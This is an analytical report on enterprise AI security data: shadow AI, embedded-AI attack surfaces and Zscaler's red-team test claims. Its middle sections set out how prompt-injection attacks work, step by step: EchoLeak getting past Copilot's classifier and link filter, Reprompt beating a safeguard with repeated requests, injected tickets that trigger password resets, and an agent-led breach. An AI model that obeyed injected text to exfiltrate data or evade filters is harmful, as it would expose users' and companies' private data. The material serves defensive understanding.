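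Check Point Research found the opposite trend: high-risk prompts doubled from 2% to 4% of all prompts in a year. The rate in business services was 5.91%. Check Point uses its own definition of "high-risk" and has different customers, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Together, though, they make it hard to say whether the average prompt has become riskier. The evidence that the number of incidents grew is stronger, and Netskope's 57% increase over the year is much easier to believe than Zscaler's 141-fold increase.

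The vendors also disagree about which data is most at risk. Source code was the largest category of Netskope's violations for 2025, at 42%, but by July SecurityBrief Asia reported that source code and regulated data, such as health and financial records, were tied at 35%. In manufacturing, Netskope put regulated data at 57% and source code at 9%. According to the National Law Review's summary, Verizon's 2026 breach report found that source code was the most common type of data submitted to outside AI models. Kiteworks, another security vendor, says Verizon's sample contained 858,440 data loss prevention (DLP) events.

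Zscaler's ranking, which puts names first and source code fifth, differs from the others. Zscaler ranks individual rules, while Netskope groups them into broad categories, and a rule that looks for names will match far more text than one that looks for code. A company deciding what to protect first would learn more from checking a sample of its own violations by hand than from these rankings.

These counts include only uploads that the software checks. Half of the organisations in Netskope's 2025 data had no enforceable data protection rules for AI applications, so their staff could have uploaded sensitive data without it appearing in any of the counts.

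## Shadow AI and the limits of what traffic shows

Shadow AI includes the use of unapproved accounts as well as unapproved tools. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) defines it slightly more broadly, as AI use without the employer's approval or oversight. Akamai adds that security teams can't monitor shadow AI and compliance teams can't audit it. However, a company may see every visit to a chatbot it never approved, and it may have no record of what staff type into one it did approve.

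It can be unclear whether a company has approved an employee's use of AI. In IBM's 2026 study of organisations that had suffered data breaches, 68% had no policies to oversee AI use or manage shadow AI, according to the legal blog Alston Privacy. An employee who uses ChatGPT at such a company has neither permission nor a rule against it. Some surveys would count that as shadow AI and others might not.

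### Four forms of shadow AI

The most familiar form of shadow AI is an unapproved tool. A sales manager might paste a contract into a free translation site, and the company would not know where the site stores the text, for how long, or who can read it. Akamai's example is DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that spread through companies before their security teams had reviewed it. US policymakers considered restricting DeepSeek in 2026, partly because it processes data outside US jurisdiction. Zscaler also expects attackers to release malicious assistants that work like real ones.

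An employee can also use an approved tool through a personal account. The software may be the same, but the provider's consumer terms apply. The company can't delete the chats, and the employee keeps them after changing jobs.

Extensions are small programs that add features to a browser or a programmer's editor. An extension that summarises web pages must be able to read them, including pages from the company's internal systems. Some extensions can also read cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise a user who has already logged in. Anyone who steals such a cookie may be able to get into the account without a password.

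In Akamai's LayerX data, 18% of AI extensions requested access to cookies, compared with 7% of all extensions. About 16% had publicly known vulnerabilities, compared with 11%. Nearly 18% of users at companies with 1,000 to 2,500 employees had at least one AI extension, though Akamai doesn't say how many of these extensions the employer had approved.

LayerX's researchers demonstrated how an extension could steal credentials from Cursor, an AI coding tool:

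1. The attacker publishes an extension that looks harmless, such as a colour theme.
2. A programmer installs it in Cursor, which gives no warning.
3. The extension opens a file on the laptop where Cursor keeps login details and the keys to paid AI services.
4. It sends them to the attacker, who can run up bills on those services and may be able to reach the company's source code.

An AI agent that an employee sets up can do harm in another way, because it acts with the employee's logins. In 2025 LayerX analysed an attack on Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity. In the attack, an employee clicks a link that contains instructions for Comet's agent. The agent then collects private information, encodes it so that security checks don't recognise it, and sends it to the attacker's server. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text to make an AI system follow the attacker's instructions.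 Approving Comet would not have prevented the attack, but a company that doesn't know about an agent can't limit what the agent can access.

### Does Zscaler measure shadow AI?

Zscaler treats approved AI as "the primary risk surface" because "mainstream, sanctioned" tools account for most AI activity, whereas ITPro emphasised shadow AI. However, Zscaler's published data don't show which tools each customer had approved, and companies don't always approve mainstream tools. Grammarly had the most traffic of any application, and customers blocked more than half of its requests. Zscaler also lists ChatGPT use as an example of shadow AI in its section on risks.

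Allowed requests don't reliably measure approved use either, because they include personal accounts. Akamai found that 61% of ChatGPT conversations were on personal accounts. If the rate among Zscaler's customers was similar, most of the ChatGPT use they allowed could have been shadow AI.

Blocked traffic shows which tools companies didn't want staff to use, but it doesn't measure shadow AI, because the blocks prevented that use. Some of the blocked requests also probably came from background software. A company that blocks nothing would have no blocked traffic but could still have a great deal of shadow AI.

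Zscaler could not match 33% of AI traffic to a named application because the sites were missing from its list of known applications. An employer could still have approved them. This group might include a specialist tool that a hospital had vetted and bought, but it would not include an employee's personal ChatGPT account.

To measure shadow AI, Zscaler would need to compare its traffic records with each customer's list of approved tools and separate personal logins from company ones. The report does neither, so ITPro's claim that shadow AI is rising needs other evidence.

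### The CISA case

Madhu Gottumukkala, the interim head of CISA, put internal documents into ChatGPT, a public AI tool. Politico reported this on 27 January 2026, the day Zscaler published its report, and ITPro linked the incident to the rise of shadow AI.

Akamai says the material included sensitive operational information and describes the upload as a mistake by a highly trained user doing routine work, so expertise evidently doesn't always prevent such mistakes. The upload was shadow AI if the agency hadn't approved his use of ChatGPT, but Akamai doesn't say whether it had. Either way, a count of web requests would have shown only ordinary visits to ChatGPT.

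### Direct measurements

LayerX's software can tell which kind of account an employee uses, so Akamai's study comes closer to measuring shadow AI. Three other sources help check its findings: Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, IBM's 2026 breach study as reported by Cybersecurity Dive, and Netskope's figures in ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year*.

| Source | What it measured | Result | Sample |
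| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Akamai | AI conversations through personal accounts | 47% | LayerX customers; number and dates not given |
| Netskope | Generative AI users who used personal accounts at least some of the time | 47%, down from the year before | Netskope customers |
| Verizon | Users who reached AI services through non-corporate accounts on company devices | 67%, slightly down | Number of users not given in the summary |
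| IBM | Security incidents involving shadow AI | 43%, more than double the year before | 602 organisations, all of which had suffered a breach |

The two 47% figures match by coincidence, since Akamai counted conversations and Netskope counted people. Akamai's figure excludes the 8% of conversations on personal plans registered to a work email address. Adding them brings the share outside a business licence to about 55%. Some of these conversations may be harmless, such as a request for a recipe, or permitted, since some employers allow personal accounts.

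Verizon's data support the claim that shadow AI is growing, but not in the way its press release suggests. The release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), puts employee use of unapproved AI at 45%, three times the previous year's level. But the report's summary gives 45% as the share of employees who regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not", up from 15%.

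The number of people using non-corporate accounts probably rose sharply. If Verizon's 67% applies to regular users, about 30% of all employees used AI this way (0.67 × 0.45), while a year earlier it would have been a little over 10%. The share of AI users with such accounts fell slightly, but there were about three times as many AI users. Verizon also found that shadow AI had become the third most common non-malicious insider action in its data loss prevention records, after shadow AI's share quadrupled.

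IBM's 43% is alarming but easy to misread. *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches* (Callahan, 2026) gives the previous year's figure as 20% and treats both as shares of all breaches, whereas Cybersecurity Dive refers to security incidents. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the figure can't show how likely a typical company is to have one. An incident that involves shadow AI may also have had another cause, and companies that start looking for shadow AI will find more of it.

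In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), about one in five organisations reported a breach of their AI models or applications. They may well have approved those systems, so this figure should not be added to the 43%.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* attributes 53% of companies' losses from insider risks to "employee negligence driven by shadow AI", using a figure from the security vendor DTEX. The survey covered 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations. The cost of shadow AI alone must be lower than 53%, unless it played a part in every incident of negligence or error, because that share equals the cost of all such incidents, $10.3 million out of $19.5 million. The category includes ignoring IT warnings and pressing the wrong button.

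### How concentrated is AI use?

Akamai advises companies to focus on their heaviest AI users. In LayerX's data, the average user had 36 AI conversations, half of users had 12 or fewer, and the top 5% had at least 144 each. The Hacker News' *The Outsized Shadow* (2026) reports that the top 5% use AI at 12 times the rate of the bottom half. That figure appears to come from dividing 144 by 12, which compares the least active of the heavy users with the median user, so the gap between the two groups' averages is almost certainly larger.

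Akamai doesn't publish each group's share of all conversations, but its numbers set some limits:

- The top 5% had at least 0.05 × 144 = 7.2 of every 36 conversations, or 20%.
- The bottom half had at most 0.5 × 12 = 6 of every 36, or 17%.

The top 5% could account for as much as 85% if everyone else used AI as little as these numbers allow. Akamai's claim that a relatively small group generates the majority of AI interactions may be true, but the published numbers don't establish it.

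These figures also combine approved and unapproved use. A programmer who spends all day with a company-licensed assistant is a heavy user but may use no shadow AI. Heavy users have more chances to leak something, and Akamai says they are more likely to share sensitive data, though it gives no rate. The Hacker News calls them companies' biggest security risk, but supporting that claim would require comparing them with other risks.

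Or Eshed, an Akamai vice president, told The Hacker News that the dozens of smaller tools favoured by heavy users arguably pose a greater risk than the big chatbots. Akamai found that the four most popular AI applications each reach more than 20% of staff on average. Applications ranked below tenth each reach less than 5%, and the share is close to zero by the thirtieth. Small tools may be harder to vet, but personal ChatGPT accounts probably receive far more company data because many more people use ChatGPT.

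### Gartner's forecast

The only number for shadow AI in ITPro's article on Zscaler is a November 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner that up to 40% of enterprises worldwide would have a breach related to shadow AI by 2030. As ITPro words it, the forecast would be hard to prove wrong, because any result from 0% to 40% would fit.

If the true figure were 40%, spread evenly over five years, each company would face a risk of about 10% a year. IBM's 43% isn't evidence for or against that rate, because it comes only from breached organisations and Gartner's forecast is about all enterprises.

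### The dispute over bans

Zscaler advises companies to first block or limit AI tools they have not vetted, and then allow those that pass a review. It argues that blocking removes the immediate exposure and gives security teams time to assess the tools. It also says the organisations that avoided incidents were those that introduced AI in controlled phases, but gives no figures to support this.

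Critics respond that bans push staff towards tools the company can't see, and Desai and colleagues at Zscaler acknowledge that this often happens. Kiteworks writes that "prohibition fails" and compares AI bans with the old rules against sending work to personal email accounts, which employees ignored for convenience. In Akamai's *Nearly Half of Enterprise AI Use Bypasses Corporate Security*, Eshed tells security leaders to move away from blocking AI. Kiteworks and Akamai both sell products for supervising permitted use, and neither tests what happens after a ban.

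The most relevant evidence comes from an annual survey of security chiefs by Proofpoint, another vendor. According to The Hacker News' *The Sixth Voice of the CISO Data Shows Cyber Risk Has Moved* (2026), 78% of respondents said their organisation blocked or restricted generative AI tools in 2026, up from 59% in 2025. The share reporting a material loss of sensitive information fell from the year before but was still more than half.

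This is consistent with restrictions working, but it is only a correlation. The survey question combines total bans with partial limits. Security chiefs can also report only the losses they know about, so a ban that moved leaks onto employees' phones would reduce reported losses too.

The data on personal accounts are weak evidence against the critics. As restrictions became more common, the share of AI users on personal accounts fell in both Netskope's and Verizon's data. But the fall may only reflect employers buying more business licences, and neither source would capture AI use on an employee's own phone.

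Whether banning a chatbot reduces leaks depends partly on how well the company could have supervised its use. Suppose staff want to send it 100 confidential prompts a month. If the company allows the chatbot and its data loss prevention software stops 70 of them, 30 get through. If the company bans the chatbot, staff may send some of the prompts from their phones, where the software can't block them. The ban reduces leaks if they send fewer than 30 this way and increases leaks if they send more.

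By this reasoning, a company without such software risks the least by banning AI, because all 100 prompts would have got through anyway. Half of the organisations in Netskope's 2025 data were in roughly that position, so Zscaler's advice to block first seems reasonable for them. A ban is more likely to backfire at a company with good monitoring and staff who rely heavily on AI. The calculation treats every leak as equally harmful, but a prompt sent from a personal account may do more damage if the provider keeps it longer or trains on it.

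Blocking unapproved coding extensions and agents on company laptops should push less activity out of the company's view than blocking chatbots. An employee can easily open a chatbot on a phone, but an extension or agent is much less useful without access to the company's files and systems.

Buying staff a business licence may reduce their use of personal accounts more than a ban would. In Akamai's data, 91% of conversations in Microsoft 365 Copilot and 98% in Gemini Enterprise ran through company accounts, compared with 36% in the consumer version of Copilot. High percentages are expected in the business products, though, because Microsoft and Google designed them for company accounts. A better test would be whether staff use their personal accounts less after their employer buys them a licence.

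## How AI features in business software open ways in

Zscaler uses the term "embedded AI" for features inside ordinary business software that run a model only at certain moments, for example to summarise a thread or suggest a reply. An employee who clicks "Summarise" in a ticketing system may not think of it as using an AI tool. The employee's browser contacts the ticketing vendor as usual, and the vendor's servers typically pass the text to a model, so a traffic checkpoint on the customer's side would record only a visit to the ticketing system.

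Zscaler describes embedded AI as one of the fastest-growing sources of AI risk, but its report doesn't measure it. *What AI Risks Are Hiding in Your Apps?* (2026), an article Zscaler wrote for the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, relies on Gartner surveys instead. In one of them, 71% of cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that staff were using embedded AI features without the required risk checks, but the figure doesn't separate suspicion from evidence. Zscaler also says in the article that embedded AI makes up over 40% of companies' AI use, apparently based on a 2024 survey.

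Embedded AI can enlarge a company's attack surface without anyone at the company deciding to adopt it. Zscaler warns that vendors often switch these features on by default, so a routine update could let an approved application read email or files it couldn't read before, without changing the number of applications the company uses.

Zscaler names four ways an AI assistant can lead to harm. It may surface files that too many people can open, outsiders may plant instructions in text it reads, its suppliers may have weaknesses, and it may be able to take actions as well as summarise.

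### Files that too many people can open

An AI assistant usually has the same permissions as the person using it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, can access its user's emails, chats, calendar and documents. Suppose someone in human resources saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder that the whole company can open. Without an assistant, a colleague would have to know about the file or guess the right search term to find it. With one, a colleague who asks what managers earn may get an answer from the spreadsheet without looking for the file.

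The assistant is just as useful to an attacker who has stolen an employee's password. Asking it a few questions could replace days of looking through folders, and permission checks wouldn't stop the attacker, because the stolen account is allowed to open the files.

The underlying weakness is the folder's settings, which would leave the spreadsheet open to everyone even if the company removed the assistant. Correcting them solves the problem whether or not the company uses AI.

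### Why models follow text they should only read

A language model works on one long sequence of text. When an employee asks an AI assistant about an invoice, the software builds that sequence from its vendor's instructions, the employee's question, and any emails or files found by a search, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model is trained to follow instructions, and nothing in the sequence forces it to treat a sentence from a stranger's email differently from one the employee typed.

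Database programmers can reliably solve a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so the database never runs a customer's name as a command, whatever characters the name contains. Language models have no equivalent, because the same process interprets both instructions and data.

Developers can put markers around outside text and train the model to ignore instructions between them. This makes the model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, but the attacker can keep rewording them until a version works. The model also can't disregard every instruction in an email. If a client writes "please send the revised contract by Friday", a good summary has to mention the request.

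Repeated attempts can defeat filters that look for prompt injection. If a filter catches 99% of malicious emails and its misses are independent, an attacker who sends 100 different versions has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real filters tend to miss similar messages together, and a burst of attempts may alert the vendor, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, a 99% catch rate, which would be excellent for a spam filter, may be too low when one missed email can expose a company's files.

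### From an outside email to stolen data

The accounting firm in the earlier example had an assistant that reads its shared mailbox. If the assistant can also search client files, an attack could go like this:

1. The attacker sends the firm an email that looks like a routine question about an invoice. It also contains text meant for the assistant.
2. An employee asks the assistant about this week's invoices. The assistant's search finds the attacker's email along with genuine client records, and the software puts all of them into the model's input.
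3. The model follows the attacker's text and picks out a client's bank details.
4. It writes the details into a web address on the attacker's server, as part of a link or an image in its reply. When the employee's browser loads the image, it sends the address, and the bank details with it, to the attacker.

An attacker can steal data from a mailbox without breaking into it or stealing a password. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns that this danger arises whenever a system has access to private data, takes in text that an attacker may have written, and can send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A company can prevent this kind of theft by removing any one of the three.

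| Link in the attack | Defence | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside text reaches the assistant | Exclude outside email from the assistant's searches | Staff lose help with client correspondence; shared documents may still carry the text |
| The model follows the text | Filters and training against prompt injection | Some attempts still work |
| The assistant can reach private data | Limit its access to the files the task needs | The attacker can still get those files |
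| Data can leave | Block images and links to unapproved sites, and stop the assistant fetching web pages | An approved site may pass data on |

The second defence only lowers the odds of a successful attack. The others can remove a link if the company applies them strictly, but they also make the assistant much less useful. For example, an accounting assistant that can't read clients' emails or open their files is safe from this attack, but it can't help much with the accounts.

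### EchoLeak and Reprompt

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, showed that this kind of attack worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single email could make Copilot leak company data, a flaw they named EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could take anything in Copilot's context, which is the text available to the model while it prepares an answer. The attack was "zero-click", meaning the user didn't have to click on anything. Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May.

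Microsoft already had defences against prompt injection, but an attacker could get past several of them with one carefully written email. *EchoLeak*, a George Washington University case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack evaded a classifier designed to detect it and then got around a safeguard that removes links.

There are no known victims. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and reports no evidence of malicious use and that customers did not need to install anything. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* reports Microsoft's stronger statement that attackers did not get any sensitive user data. Microsoft is in the best position to know because it runs the service, but it has an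 interest in reassuring its customers.

The security company Varonis found the Reprompt attack in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Copilot, and explains it in *Reprompt*. The victim only had to click once, on a link to Microsoft's genuine Copilot site. The link contained a prompt, which Copilot ran as soon as the page loaded, as though the user had typed it. Copilot's safeguard against sending out personal data covered only the first web request, so a repeated request got past it.

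The attacker's server could then send Copilot further instructions based on Copilot's earlier answers. Varonis says an attacker could ask for the user's location, holiday plans, past conversations or a summary of the files opened that day. The theft could continue after the user closed the chat. A security team examining the link would have found only the first instruction, because the rest came later from the server.

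Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Varonis describes only its own tests and mentions no real attacks, though the article's title could suggest that criminals had used the flaw.

Zscaler presents EchoLeak and Reprompt as "real-world" exploits of embedded AI. Both flaws were real, and EchoLeak is strong evidence that an AI feature can give attackers a new way into a company. Reprompt is weaker evidence, because Varonis says it did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. An employee who used Copilot Personal for work could still have been exposed, but that would usually be a case of shadow AI.

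Better evidence came in June 2026, after Zscaler's report, when Varonis announced SearchLeak, a similar attack on Copilot's search feature for businesses that also begins with a prompt inside a link. Varonis considers it more dangerous for organisations because the assistant can access the same company data as its user. Other researchers had already studied prompts in links to ChatGPT and Perplexity, so the problem isn't specific to Microsoft.

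### When the assistant can act

An assistant that can make changes would still be unsafe even if every channel for sending data out were blocked. For example, a help-desk assistant might be able to read support tickets and reset passwords. An outsider could submit a ticket with text that makes it reset an employee's password and send the new one to the outsider's address. The outsider could then get into the account without the assistant ever revealing a confidential file.

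An assistant that only writes summaries can do damage too, if someone acts on what it writes. Text hidden in a supplier's email could make the assistant report that the supplier has changed banks, and an employee might then pay the attacker. Zscaler says manipulated output can affect later decisions in ways that are hard to trace, but gives no example of an attack that worked this way.

Requiring a person to approve each action would stop the password reset if that person checked the request. It would protect the payment less well, because the employee who approves it may be relying on the false summary. Calling the supplier to confirm the bank details would work better, and companies already need that rule for ordinary fraudulent emails.

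### Models and connectors from outside

An AI feature can depend on several companies. A ticketing vendor might use one supplier's model, search the customer's documents with another company's service, and add connectors that fetch data from other applications. A connector often holds a digital key that lets it read those applications without anyone logging in. An attacker who steals the key may be able to read the same data.

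The number of model suppliers can grow quickly. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a company with 20 approved applications, each sending data to a different model under different privacy terms. The company may have reviewed all 20 vendors without knowing which model suppliers those vendors use.

Zscaler's own example of the supply-chain risk is a flaw it discovered in Keras, a free software library for building machine-learning models. Companies that develop their own AI often start with a model file that someone else has published. Zscaler found that a malicious file could make Keras read private files on the computer that loaded it:

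1. The attacker publishes a model on a public site such as Hugging Face.
2. A setting in the model file is supposed to show where Keras can find the model's vocabulary, the list of words it recognises. The attacker makes it point to a private file that is likely to exist on the victim's computer, such as one that holds login keys.
3. An engineer loads the model. Keras opens the private file and copies its contents into the model's vocabulary.
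4. The attacker obtains the loaded model, or finds some other way to read its vocabulary, and extracts the keys.

Keras had a recommended "safe mode" for loading models, but NIST's *CVE-2025-12058 Detail*, the US government's database entry for the flaw, says this mode did not properly restrict this kind of file access. Engineers who used it were therefore still exposed. The model's file-path setting could also point to a web address, and on a rented cloud server this could expose the credentials it uses to reach other systems.

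The last step of the attack is hard to complete. In one of Zscaler's scenarios, the attacker gets the keys by downloading the model again. But loading a model doesn't change the public copy, so the victim would first have to upload the altered version somewhere the attacker could reach. The flaw scores 5.9 out of 10 for severity, or "medium", because the attack could cause a serious loss of data but is difficult to carry out.

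Zscaler reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and the Keras team released a fix 24 days later. In the official record, MITRE's *Vulnerability in Keras Model.load_model Leading to Arbitrary Local File Loading and SSRF* (2025), CISA listed no known exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack. Unlike EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed on its own servers, the Keras flaw remains on any computer whose owner has not installed the update.

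Zscaler predicted that attackers would increasingly target the components behind AI systems in 2026, and at least one serious case followed. Attackers got into Mercor, an Anthropic supplier that recruits people to give feedback on AI models, through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that programmers use to connect software to different models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that information stolen in the breach helped a group guess the online location of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted access to.

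### The entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 Cathedral, an AI security startup, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents used flaws in third-party business software. Cathedral did the work under an Anthropic programme that rewards outside researchers for finding weaknesses. Most public information about the work comes from the Washington Post's reading of a draft of Cathedral's report and from Anthropic's response.

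Cathedral and Anthropic agree that Cathedral got into Anthropic's systems, but they emphasise different things. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, reports that Cathedral's agents found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic said the researchers reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which included business contacts and basic user account records. It said they did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model.

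Anthropic also said the researchers had tried unsuccessfully for several days to break into its own software before they took this route. The 12 hours may therefore cover only part of the effort.

Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum. No one has independently confirmed either account, according to Chowdhary (2026) in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. Both companies have an interest in how the public sees the incident, since Cathedral sells cybersecurity and Anthropic's customers trust it with their data.

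Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day. It also disabled the affected software until the vendor confirmed a fix, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a report from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网. *EEUU* (2026), from the Peruvian news site Crónica Viva, adds that Anthropic had no evidence of anyone else using the flaws.

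Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the Post. He considered the findings significant and said Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but described third-party connections as a problem for companies in general.

The incident is good evidence that connected business software can expose even a company with strong defences around its main product. It is much weaker evidence about embedded AI, because neither the vendors nor the flaws are public, and the software may have had no AI features. AI clearly helped with the attack, but Chowdhary's statement that every company buying software "now" has the same exposure is misleading, because companies had that exposure long before they used AI.

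AI features may also give intruders more to steal. Automatic transcription leaves a searchable record of conversations that might otherwise have gone unrecorded. Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's meeting transcripts, though none of the accounts establishes whether AI produced them.

### When does AI add a new way in?

An AI feature creates a new way in if the attack would be impossible with the feature switched off. The salary spreadsheet would still be open to the whole company without the assistant, which only makes an old weakness easier to use. Copilot did create the way in for EchoLeak, because the email would otherwise have been harmless text in an inbox.

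The Keras flaw is an old kind of mistake. NIST lists it under "deserialization of untrusted data", a category that also covers ordinary software that loads files without enough checks. But only companies that load outside models with Keras can be attacked this way, so adopting AI did enlarge their attack surface. The test can't settle the Anthropic case until someone names the software involved.

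Making an old weakness easier to exploit can matter as much as adding a new one. Suppose a company usually detects a stolen password within a day, and an intruder needs three days to find anything valuable by hand. Most intruders would leave with little. If an AI assistant cut the search to an hour, many of the same break-ins would become serious.

Zscaler's counts of requests and applications don't capture either effect. A company with 50 writing tools that receive only what staff paste into them may be less exposed to an attack like EchoLeak than a company with one assistant connected to its email and files. The number of AI features that can read outside text, reach private data and send data out would better measure this risk. Security teams would also need to count the features that can take actions, since those can do harm without sending data out.

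## The test in which AI systems failed within minutes

Traffic records can't show how an AI system behaves under attack, so Zscaler also tested some systems directly. It made more than 222,000 simulated attacks on AI systems in 25 or more "enterprise environments", a term it doesn't define. Zscaler reports these results:

- Half of the systems had their first "critical failure" within 16 minutes, and 90% had one within 87 minutes.
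- The fastest failure took one second.
- In 72% of enterprises, "the very first test" found a critical vulnerability.
- Every system had at least one critical vulnerability.

Zscaler adds that about 199,000 of the attacks "completed successfully without error". Zscaler's *Probe Run View*, a page of the testing tool's manual, uses "error" to mean a problem communicating with the AI system, so the figure counts attacks that produced a result, whether or not they worked. About one attack in ten ran into a communication problem.

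### Where the data came from

The data almost certainly came from software made by SPLX, an AI-testing company that Zscaler bought shortly before publishing the report. SiliconANGLE's *Zscaler acquires Splx to enhance AI app inspection and protection* covered the purchase on 3 November 2025. SPLX was founded in 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *Zscaler Acquires AI Security Company SPLX*. Techzine's *Zscaler protects the entire AI lifecycle after acquiring SPLX* reports that SPLX's automated red teaming included more than 5,000 attack simulations.

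Zscaler's case study credits only "Zscaler red teaming", but it uses SPLX's terms. SPLX's software runs sets of tests called probes, and the categories in Zscaler's table of failures are the names of those probes, including "Competitor Check" and "URL Check". The attack strategies also match, including "Tree of Attack" and "Delayed Attack". SPLX, which also called itself SplxAI, described the same system of probes, strategies and variations in its manual before Zscaler bought the company.

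The report came out 12 weeks after the purchase, and Zscaler doesn't say when the tests were run. SPLX's customers may therefore have run some of them before then, on their own systems. Companies often test a chatbot before launch to find its faults, and the tool accepts systems still in development, so systems already in use might do better.

In a brochure for Australia and New Zealand, Zscaler attributes the results to "ethical hackers" who imitate real attackers. In the press release, it refers to "controlled scans" instead. People may have set up the scans, but 16 minutes is probably how long the software took.

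### What counted as a failure

Zscaler's manual describes a test roughly as follows:

1. The customer connects an AI application, such as a customer-service chatbot, describes its purpose and chooses which probes to run. Each probe looks for one kind of weakness.
2. The software uses AI to write the attacks. It may disguise a message by translating it or converting it to Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of characters that a filter may not recognise.
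3. The software sends the attacks to the application, one probe after another.
4. It automatically marks each attack as passed (the application resisted) or failed, and gives an explanation.
5. The customer can overturn the verdict or accept the risk, as Zscaler's *Test Case Results* explains.

Some of these "attacks" are ordinary questions. The manual uses "attack" and "test case" interchangeably, and Zscaler's *Test Case Parametrization* includes test cases that imitate a regular user without an adversarial prompt.

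The table below lists the case study's failure rates alongside the definitions from four more pages of the manual: Zscaler's *Security*, *Business Alignment*, *Safety* and *Hallucination & Trustworthiness*.

| Probe | Failure rate | What the AI system does when it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | 49% | Shows prejudice or favouritism towards a group |
| Off Topic | 47% | Strays from its purpose or discusses divisive subjects |
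| Manipulation | 45% | Encourages users to share sensitive data or run harmful commands |
| Competitor Check | 45% | Favours a competitor or sends customers to one |
| Intentional Misuse | 44% | Does things outside its intended scope |
| Q&A | 44% | Gives answers that don't match a prepared list |
| URL Check | 43% | Gives wrong or invented web addresses |
| URL Check, one shot | 36% | As above |
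| Privacy Violation | 33% | Shares confidential information or helps with surveillance |
| Phishing | 30% | Asks for login or payment details, or follows instructions that put data at risk |

Only manipulation and phishing come from the manual's security category. A bank's chatbot fails the off-topic probe if it gives a customer a pasta recipe, even though no one has breached its security. A manipulation failure is more serious because the chatbot might persuade a customer to enter card details. But Zscaler says the security probes examine the model's behaviour and "do not scan infrastructure", so a failure doesn't show that an attacker could get into the company's network.

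This top ten does not include the three probes closest to a break-in, which test whether the AI system can be made to run program code, reveal private documents or leak internal information. Their failure rates must have been 30% or lower, unless Zscaler left them out of the table. A low rate could still be alarming, since a chatbot that discloses confidential files in 5% of tests is more dangerous than one that goes off topic in 47%.

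Testing AI systems for more than security is normal. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a guide from the Singapore government agency IMDA, covers inaccuracy, bias, undesirable content, data leakage and adversarial prompts as separate risks. Palo Alto Networks, a rival security vendor, added checks for brand damage in January 2026, according to its *AI Red Teaming*. Zscaler's range of tests is therefore reasonable, but its publicity describes all the failures as though they were break-ins.

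### From "critical failure" to "compromised"

In the press release, Zscaler says that 90% of systems were "compromised in under 90 minutes". The report itself is inconsistent, referring to critical failures in the case study but stating in the key findings that most systems "can be breached in just 16 minutes". In a reference guide for programmers who use the tool, Zscaler defines a failed test case much more cautiously, as "potential risk detected".

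News outlets differed in how much of this language they adopted. Infosecurity Magazine repeated "compromised", while the trade site CIO Dive referred to each system's "first major failure". When the 16-minute figure reappeared with a later Zscaler study, eSecurity Planet's *Zscaler Finds Critical AI Security Gaps Across Enterprises* described 90% of "environments" as compromised, which readers could easily take to mean whole company networks.

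Zscaler doesn't explain what makes a failure critical. The tool gives each probe a risk priority from low to critical, with a default that depends on whether the application is public or internal and whether it searches documents. SplxAI's manual says customers could change the priority. If Zscaler used these priorities in the study, a failure would count as critical because of the probe that found it, however mild the actual reply, so one slightly biased answer could qualify.

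Other results in the case study cast doubt on the claim that every system was compromised. Zscaler sorts the vulnerabilities into five areas and counts the "pairs" affected in each: 64 for security, 61 for safety, 57 for business alignment, 40 for hallucination and trustworthiness, and 18 for customers' own tests. It reports the 64 security pairs as 67.3684% of the total, so there must have been 95 pairs (64 ÷ 0.673684).

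Zscaler doesn't define "pair". Each pair may combine a company with one of its AI systems, which would mean about four systems per environment. In that case, 31 of the 95 systems had no recorded security vulnerability, either because they resisted the attacks or because nobody tested them for security.

### Why a 100% result says little

With enough attempts, almost any AI system will fail at least once. Zscaler made an average of about 8,900 attempts per environment (222,000 ÷ 25), of which about 8,000 ran without error. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of making the system fail, the chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

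If each attack has a *p* = 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* = 8,000 attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or 99.97%. With 8,900 attacks, it is 99.99%. An AI system that resists 999 of every 1,000 attacks would still be almost certain to fail the test.

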